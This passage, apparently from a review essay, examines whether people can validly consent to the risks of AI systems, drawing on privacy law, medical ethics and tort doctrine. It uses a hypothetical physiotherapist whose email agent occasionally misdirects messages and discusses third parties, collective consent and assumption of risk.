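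People also misunderstand what privacy notices do. In a 2009 study by Turow and colleagues, most people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy couldn't share their data without permission. In a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center, 52% thought that a privacy policy guaranteed confidentiality. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required clear and plain language, but Becher and Benoliel found in 2021 that it had hardly made notices more readable.

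These studies are old, and none concerns the risks of an AI system. People may well read more carefully before letting an agent use their bank account than before visiting an online shop, but careful reading doesn't guarantee understanding. Volunteers for medical trials get a formal explanation of the risks, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many still don't understand the statistics or realise that they might receive a placebo.

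Opacity is less of an obstacle to consent than it may seem, because a person can understand a system's risks without understanding how it works. Patients validly consent to drugs whose chemistry they couldn't explain. Likewise, a user needs to know what a language model can do with the access she gives it and roughly how often it goes wrong, but not why it produced a particular word. Opacity becomes a problem for consent when it stops the developer from finding out what the system can do or how often it goes wrong.

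Some risks are unknown even to the developer. Medical ethics generally allows people to consent to treatments with undiscovered side effects if science hasn't yet been able to find them. The doctor is then hiding nothing, and the patient can know that some risks may be missing. Similarly, the developer of an AI system has to say that there may be risks it doesn't know about, because a notice that lists only known risks suggests that the list is complete.

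Later updates can make accurate information out of date. Haley reported in 2022 that all 122 leading websites in his study had terms that the company could change unilaterally, and Solove compares accepting such terms to signing a blank cheque. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a similar problem for people whose data was used to train a model. Each additional round of training can take the model further from what they agreed to, so their consent becomes less valid over time.

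#### Voluntariness

A person's consent is involuntary if somebody coerces her by threatening to make her seriously worse off if she refuses. It is harder to say whether she consents freely when nobody threatens her but refusing would still leave her much worse off. *Knowledge Isn't Power* gives the example of parents whose autistic child might benefit from a social robot. They can't negotiate the contract, so they must accept its terms or do without the robot. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* makes a similar point about health services that people can hardly avoid, where consent is closer to passive acceptance.

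Yet consent can be valid even when refusing would seriously harm the person. A patient who will die without an unpleasant drug can still consent to taking it. On one philosophical view, consent is involuntary only if the offer itself unfairly takes options away. By this test, parents can freely accept a new AI tutor even if their child's school is bad. An employee who must let an agent read her messages or lose her job has a much stronger case that her consent is involuntary. If a bank closes its telephone line and tells customers to use its AI agent, whether they consent voluntarily depends on whether they were entitled to the telephone line.

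The GDPR sets a stricter standard for consent to the use of personal data. Consent does not count as free if a person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment, and EU regulators rarely accept an employee's consent to her employer's use of her data. Pressure that wouldn't invalidate consent to a medical treatment can therefore invalidate consent to data processing.

### Agreeing to what nobody can foresee

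If an AI system keeps changing after people accept it, they cannot know what they are accepting. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) calls this *radical ignorance* and argues that it doesn't always invalidate consent, because people seem able to give informed consent in other situations where they are just as ignorant. To explain this, the article proposes that imperfectly informed consent can be valid when institutions protect people's autonomy.

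Those protections might resemble the ones in medicine. In the United States, a study usually needs a review of its consent procedure before it can get federal funding. Patients may refuse treatment or change their minds, and they can sue a doctor who failed to inform them. A trial volunteer can reasonably agree without understanding everything, because other people have checked what she cannot and she can still leave.

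Applied to AI, this approach would shift attention from the wording of a notice to whether anyone independent tests the system, monitors it for harm after release and compensates the people it injures, and whether users can leave without losing their files. Without these protections, clicking to accept the same notice may not be valid consent. The validity of consent therefore depends on institutions that ordinary users can judge no better than they can judge the system.

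Other philosophers ask less of the person who consents. Some hold that consent is valid if she had a fair opportunity to understand, whether or not she used it. Others think she can validly consent if she knows her understanding is poor and wants to go ahead anyway. In *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, Fyfe and Lanphier (2025) discuss this problem for treatments that may change a patient so much that she can't imagine the result beforehand. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor goes further and denies that ignorance compromises autonomy at all.

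Why users are ignorant of a risk seems to matter more than how ignorant they are. Two developers could both release agents that sometimes forward confidential files. One has tested its agent thoroughly, missed the fault and warned users that faults may remain. The other knows about the fault and leaves it out of its notice to users. Both groups of users know equally little about the fault, but only the second developer has deceived anyone. A developer that avoids testing so that it has nothing to disclose is much more like the second than the first.

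### Solove's murky consent

Solove concludes that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction. In the United States, companies commonly treat people as consenting if they don't opt out. The GDPR requires a positive act, such as ticking a box, but that doesn't show that the person understood what they agreed to. Separate requests from thousands of organisations also wear people out. Better notices don't help much, because short ones leave out what matters and people don't read long ones. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and says he still can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

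He still doesn't want to abolish consent. Some people would gladly exchange their data for a discount, and a government that decided every case for them would override that choice. He proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as *murky*, somewhere between consent and no consent. Murky consent would give a company only a weak and restricted licence to use data, which regulators could declare invalid. The company would also have to obtain consent appropriately, avoid thwarting users' reasonable expectations, be loyal to users, and avoid unreasonable risk.

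Solove limits his argument to privacy because consent works differently in different contexts, but his diagnosis seems to apply at least as strongly to AI risk. A company writing a privacy notice can describe what it intends to do with the data, but the developer of an agent cannot list everything the agent will do.

The remedy is harder to transfer to AI agents. A regulator that finds a company's licence invalid can order the company to stop using the data, but it cannot undo an email that an agent has already sent. A weak licence for an agent would therefore have to limit the agent's powers in advance. For instance, a casual click might let it draft messages but not send them, or move files but not delete them permanently. The duty to avoid unreasonable risk also requires someone to estimate the risk, and the developer may be unable to do so. Loyalty to the user doesn't protect strangers,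 since a perfectly loyal agent might reveal a stranger's secret to help its user.

### Permission and safety

Suppose a user had the capacity to consent, understood the risks, could easily have refused, and agreed. Her valid consent supports the conclusion that the developer did not wrong her by exposing her to the risk, but it does not support the conclusion that the system is safe.

Even the first conclusion covers only what she agreed to, and agreeing to a risky activity isn't agreeing to carelessness. A patient who accepts the normal dangers of an operation can still complain if the surgeon was drunk.

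The second conclusion fails because people can validly consent to very dangerous things. A boxer consents to blows that may injure his brain. Someone with a fatal disease may sensibly take a drug with a one-in-five chance of killing her. Their consent shows that they find the risk worth taking, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

An outsider can also learn little about the size of a risk from users' consent to it. For example, one email agent might send 1 in every 10,000 messages to the wrong person, and another 1 in every 1,000. If both companies warn that their agent "may make mistakes" and 96% of users accept each warning, a user's consent is no evidence of which agent they accepted (its likelihood ratio is 1).

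A more precise warning would make people more likely to refuse the worse agent. But if users know only what is in the warning, their decisions give a regulator who has read it no further information about safety. If the regulator hears that a million people consented, it learns only about how much risk people will take.

Users who have tried a system know more about it, so their decision to keep it can be better evidence. At 1,500 messages a month, about 14% of users of the safer agent would have at least one misdirected message in the first month, compared with 78% of users of the worse one. Cancellations could therefore reveal the difference if users notice the errors. Even then, a month of use gives hardly any evidence about a disaster that strikes one user in a million.

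### An agent with access to a mailbox

In a hypothetical case, a physiotherapist named Nadia is connecting an AI agent to her work mailbox to sort her messages and draft replies. She could satisfice and click "allow" as soon as the agent sounds useful. Suppose instead that the company clearly explains that the agent misdirects about one in 10,000 of the messages it handles and may have faults that testing has not revealed. Nadia deals with 1,500 messages a month, so she can expect an error every six or seven months. She could manage without the agent, but it saves her an hour a day, so she accepts.

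If Nadia's agent sends her landlord a draft full of complaints about him, she probably has no grievance against the company, because it told her this could happen. She would have one if the company had hidden a fault it knew about or had failed to take reasonable care.

One of her patients, by contrast, never agreed to let an agent read her message, which describes a back injury and mentions that she is pregnant. Perhaps she didn't have to, because people who write to a clinic expect a receptionist to see their messages and a spam filter to scan them. That expectation might extend to an agent that sorts mail, but it is much less clear that it covers one that acts on what it reads.

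Nadia's consent doesn't cover sending the patient's message to somebody else. She has no right to do that herself, so she can't give the agent permission to do it. She chose a level of risk that suited her, but the patient would suffer the most from an error. A mistake that embarrasses Nadia might reveal the pregnancy to the patient's employer.

A month later the company replaces the model. If the new model only writes better drafts, Nadia's original consent still covers it. If it starts sending routine replies without asking, it is doing something she never agreed to, even if the access she granted allows it to send mail.

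The hardest case is a new model that does the same tasks but misdirects one message in 1,000. The description she agreed to still fits, but she can now expect 18 errors a year instead of about two. Even if she agreed to let the company update its model, the company should ask her again. She can reasonably leave small improvements and adjustments to the company, but a tenfold increase in risk might have changed her decision. The company can't treat her continued use as consent, because she may not know that anything has changed.

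Nadia can disconnect the agent at any time, but this only prevents future harm. She can't retrieve messages it has already sent. If the company used her mail for training, withdrawing her consent may achieve even less. Pistilli and Trevelin think that removing the influence of someone's data from a trained model is nearly impossible in practice.

### People nobody asked

*Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* (Green, 2023) points out that bystanders hit by self-driving cars were never asked for their consent. The law has long recognised the general problem. Levinson and Pozen explain that when a voluntary transaction harms third parties, both sides' agreement no longer creates a presumption that it benefits society, and that such harm is a common reason for restricting what people may agree to.

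The most direct solution is to ask everyone affected. In *AI Has No Rights*, Hodel and Kotut (2025) propose as an ideal that AI systems should affect only people who have explicitly approved them, including people affected by someone else's use. A system's operator would first publish an *alignment statement* covering its purpose, data, expected effects and risks. Those affected would then decide whether to sign an *approval statement*, which would set out how long their approval lasts and what happens if the system behaves differently than described. The operator would pay them for the effort of understanding the system. Anyone affected without their approval, or in a way they hadn't approved, could file a complaint.

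In one example, a teacher wants to use a language model to write quizzes, grade essays and help pupils find information. Parents and school administrators decide whether to approve this for one school year and can set conditions, such as forbidding the model to talk like a person. If the parents later discover the information about the model's environmental impact was false, the teacher stops using it and can complain to the company that supplied it. If some parents object to the model's political values, the school can do without it or add a second model with different values.

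This deals with several weaknesses of ordinary consent, since approval expires, covers a particular use and is also sought from people other than the user. But it is demanding even for a single classroom. If each of 30 families independently has a 95% chance of approving, the chance that all 30 approve is only 21%. Hodel and Kotut also suggest that political or aesthetic disagreement alone might not be enough for a complaint, although a parent could refuse approval for that reason. They acknowledge that their ideal is infeasible in practice and offer it as a contrast to the equally unrealistic idea of one system that suits everyone.

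#### The veto problem

The difficulty also arises outside AI. Contract theories derive moral rules from an agreement among all members of society. According to *Risk Ethics*, if such a theory required actual consent to every risk, each member would have a veto over any action that exposes them to risk. Driving to work exposes every pedestrian on the way to a small risk, so any one of them could forbid it. People could also use their vetoes to demand payment for risks they don't mind. A veto can also harm other people. If one resident vetoes an AI system that would speed up ambulances, other residents bear the risk of slower ones.

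Individual vetoes can work in medicine because a treatment mainly affects one identifiable patient, and her refusal usually leaves everyone else free to accept. A public AI system affects people who can't all receive separate versions of it, and often nobody can list them in advance. For example, Nadia's agent may affect anyone who writes to her and anyone her patients mention.

#### Collective and hypothetical consent

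*Collective consent* replaces unanimity with a decision by a majority or by representatives. Hodel and Kotut suggest an *approval score*, the number of people who approve a system divided by the number it affects. This removes the individual veto, but the score doesn't show who is hurt or how badly. If 10% of the people affected object, the system scores 90% whether it slightly annoys them or ruins their lives. Majority approval can therefore give a decision political authority without showing that it treats the minority fairly, so the minority need protections that the majority cannot vote away.

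*Hypothetical consent* depends on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, because they can't ask her and most people would want treatment. Similarly, many people would probably accept the general use of reliable AI email agents if they expected both to benefit as users and to bear some risk as correspondents. The argument is weaker for somebody who never uses an agent, because she bears the risk without the benefit.

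Hypothetical consent may not be consent. An unconscious patient's hypothetical consent to treatment no longer counts if she wakes up and refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about taking organs from dead people who had not objected. If this is justified, the reason may be that it helps the recipient enormously and harms the dead person much less. Similarly, if people would accept an AI risk because it is small, fairly shared and brings benefits, those features may justify the risk without appealing to consent. Stating those features openly at least makes them easier to dispute.

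A simpler rule would allow any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms, even if one person bears all the harm. Suppose that in one month an agent saves each of 1,000 users $20, while its errors cost one patient $15,000. The rule would allow this without compensating her, because the users' total gain of $20,000 exceeds her loss. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, instead tries to account for both the rights of people exposed to a risk and the rights of those who impose it. This avoids sacrificing the patient for a slightly larger total, but someone still has to decide which risks are serious enough to violate her rights.

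### Assumption of risk

US tort law, which determines when someone must compensate another person for harm, has a defence based on consent to danger, called *assumption of risk*. An injured person who knowingly and voluntarily accepted a risk may be unable to recover any compensation. Stein, in *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), argues that legal scholars have neglected how this old defence could affect people injured by AI.

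The defendant has to prove both that the person used the product voluntarily and that they understood its risks. With AI, voluntary use will often be easy to show, because early adopters are eager to try new things. But if the person has no technical training, it may be very hard to show that they understood the risks of a complex new system.

The outcome therefore depends on how strictly courts interpret "knowingly". If users only need to know that new technology can go wrong, a large majority of those injured might recover nothing. If they must fully appreciate the particular risk, almost no AI company could use the defence. A signed waiver or an instruction manual that discloses the risk helps the company, but courts may not treat it as conclusive. Many US businesses asked customers to sign such waivers during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2022 Stein still considered it unclear whether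 they were enforceable.

Over the last century, most US courts have stopped letting an unwritten assumption of risk defeat a claim completely. They now usually treat it as part of *comparative fault*, under which a court divides responsibility between the parties. A user who suffers $50,000 of damage and is 20% responsible can recover $40,000 instead of nothing. This fits AI accidents better than an all-or-nothing rule because few people are entirely careful or entirely careless with a new technology.

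Stein suggests refining the defence further with principles from informed consent. Courts would then consider what the company disclosed and what the user could have understood. But whatever standard courts adopt, the defence determines only whether one injured person can recover her losses, and doesn't show that the product was safe.

Assumption of risk also requires a choice by the person who was hurt. Nadia may have assumed the risk that her agent would embarrass her, but her patient has not assumed the risk that it would reveal her pregnancy. A patient also doesn't knowingly accept the risks of an AI system that her hospital doesn't mention. Stein cites a 2020 report that a healthcare system in Minnesota regularly used AI, without patients' knowledge, to help plan when they should go home.

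### Repairing consent

Levinson and Pozen group the responses to failing consent into four strategies. The law can accept weaker forms of consent, stop relying on consent, strengthen the rules that protect it, or change the background conditions that make it weak, such as unequal power. They think changing the rules of consent will typically not be enough to protect vulnerable people, and the evidence on better notices supports this view.

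#### Layered notices and chatbots

A *layered* notice puts a short summary in front of the full text. In 2009 McDonald and colleagues compared several formats, including a layered one, and found that people couldn't reliably understand a company's practices with any of them. Ben-Shahar and Chilton simplified notices to different degrees and found essentially no effect on what people understood or were willing to disclose. Giving people finer control isn't an obvious improvement either. In a 2014 experiment by Korff and Böhme, people who chose among more privacy options regretted their choices more and were less satisfied with them.

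Layering might still help if the first layer contained different information. A notice for Nadia could say that the agent will probably misdirect one or two messages a year and that these may contain patients' details. This would be more useful to her than a simpler account of how the agent works. Keeping unrelated material separate would also help. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes how billing permissions and other standard text have made medical consent forms so long that patients rarely read or understand them.

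*Is Consent-GPT valid?* studies public attitudes to using generative AI to seek patients' consent to surgery. A chatbot could adapt the explanation to each patient by finding out what they care about, whereas a fixed form can at best contain what a reasonable person would want to know. A violinist, for example, may want to know about a small risk of numbness in one finger that most patients would ignore. A chatbot also has time to answer repeated questions.

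People may feel informed when they are not. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident even in the wrong ones, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. There is also a conflict of interest when the chatbot belongs to the company seeking consent. A developer could test whether the chatbot informs people by asking each person, before they agree, to explain in their own words what might go wrong. Their explanations would be a much better measure than the number who agree, which could rise because the chatbot is persuasive.

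#### Renewal and withdrawal

Other designs let consent change with the system. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* compares three forms of consent for medical data. *Broad consent* covers future research in a general category, *tiered consent* offers a choice between levels of sharing, and *dynamic consent* lets patients update their preferences online as new uses appear. None fully reconciles complete disclosure with practicality. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* proposes a system similar to dynamic consent, in which permissions change as AI's capabilities change.

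Asking users to renew their consent deals with updates most directly, but it takes up their attention. If someone used 20 AI services and each asked for new consent every month, she would get 240 requests a year. She would probably approve nearly all of them, as users of programming agents do with permission prompts. So companies should ask again only when a system gains a new power or becomes substantially riskier. Until she answers, the old limits should remain in force. For example, an agent that could only draft messages must not start sending them if she misses a notification.

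The right to withdraw also has to be usable. If Nadia can disconnect her agent only by losing a year of sorted mail, she may keep it despite a risk she would never have accepted at the start. Letting her export her work can reduce this loss, but withdrawing cannot undo what the agent has already done.

#### Duties that consent does not remove

Because none of these repairs is reliable, some protections should not depend on consent. *Knowledge Isn't Power*, which takes a Canadian legal perspective, compares the makers of social robots to bars. A bar profits from selling alcohol, which makes customers worse at judging how much to drink, so the law requires the bar to take steps to keep them safe even though they chose to drink. A company that profits from making a robot or chatbot emotionally engaging might have similar duties to users whose judgement the product's design impairs.

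A duty of safety that applies even to well-informed adults is open to the objection that it is paternalistic, because it can prevent them from taking risks they have good reason to take, as people do when they join a drug trial. This is a serious objection to strict limits on what users may risk for themselves. It is weaker against duties to be honest about known faults, test for foreseeable ones and let people withdraw, since these mostly make a person's choice more informed and easier to reverse.

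The objection doesn't apply to duties that protect other people. In the British case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a woman drank ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail. The court held that the manufacturer owed her reasonable care even though she had no contract with it. Nadia's patient has no contract with the company that makes the email agent either. The patient was never given a choice, so a duty of care towards her would restrict what Nadia and the company may do without overriding any decision of the patient's.
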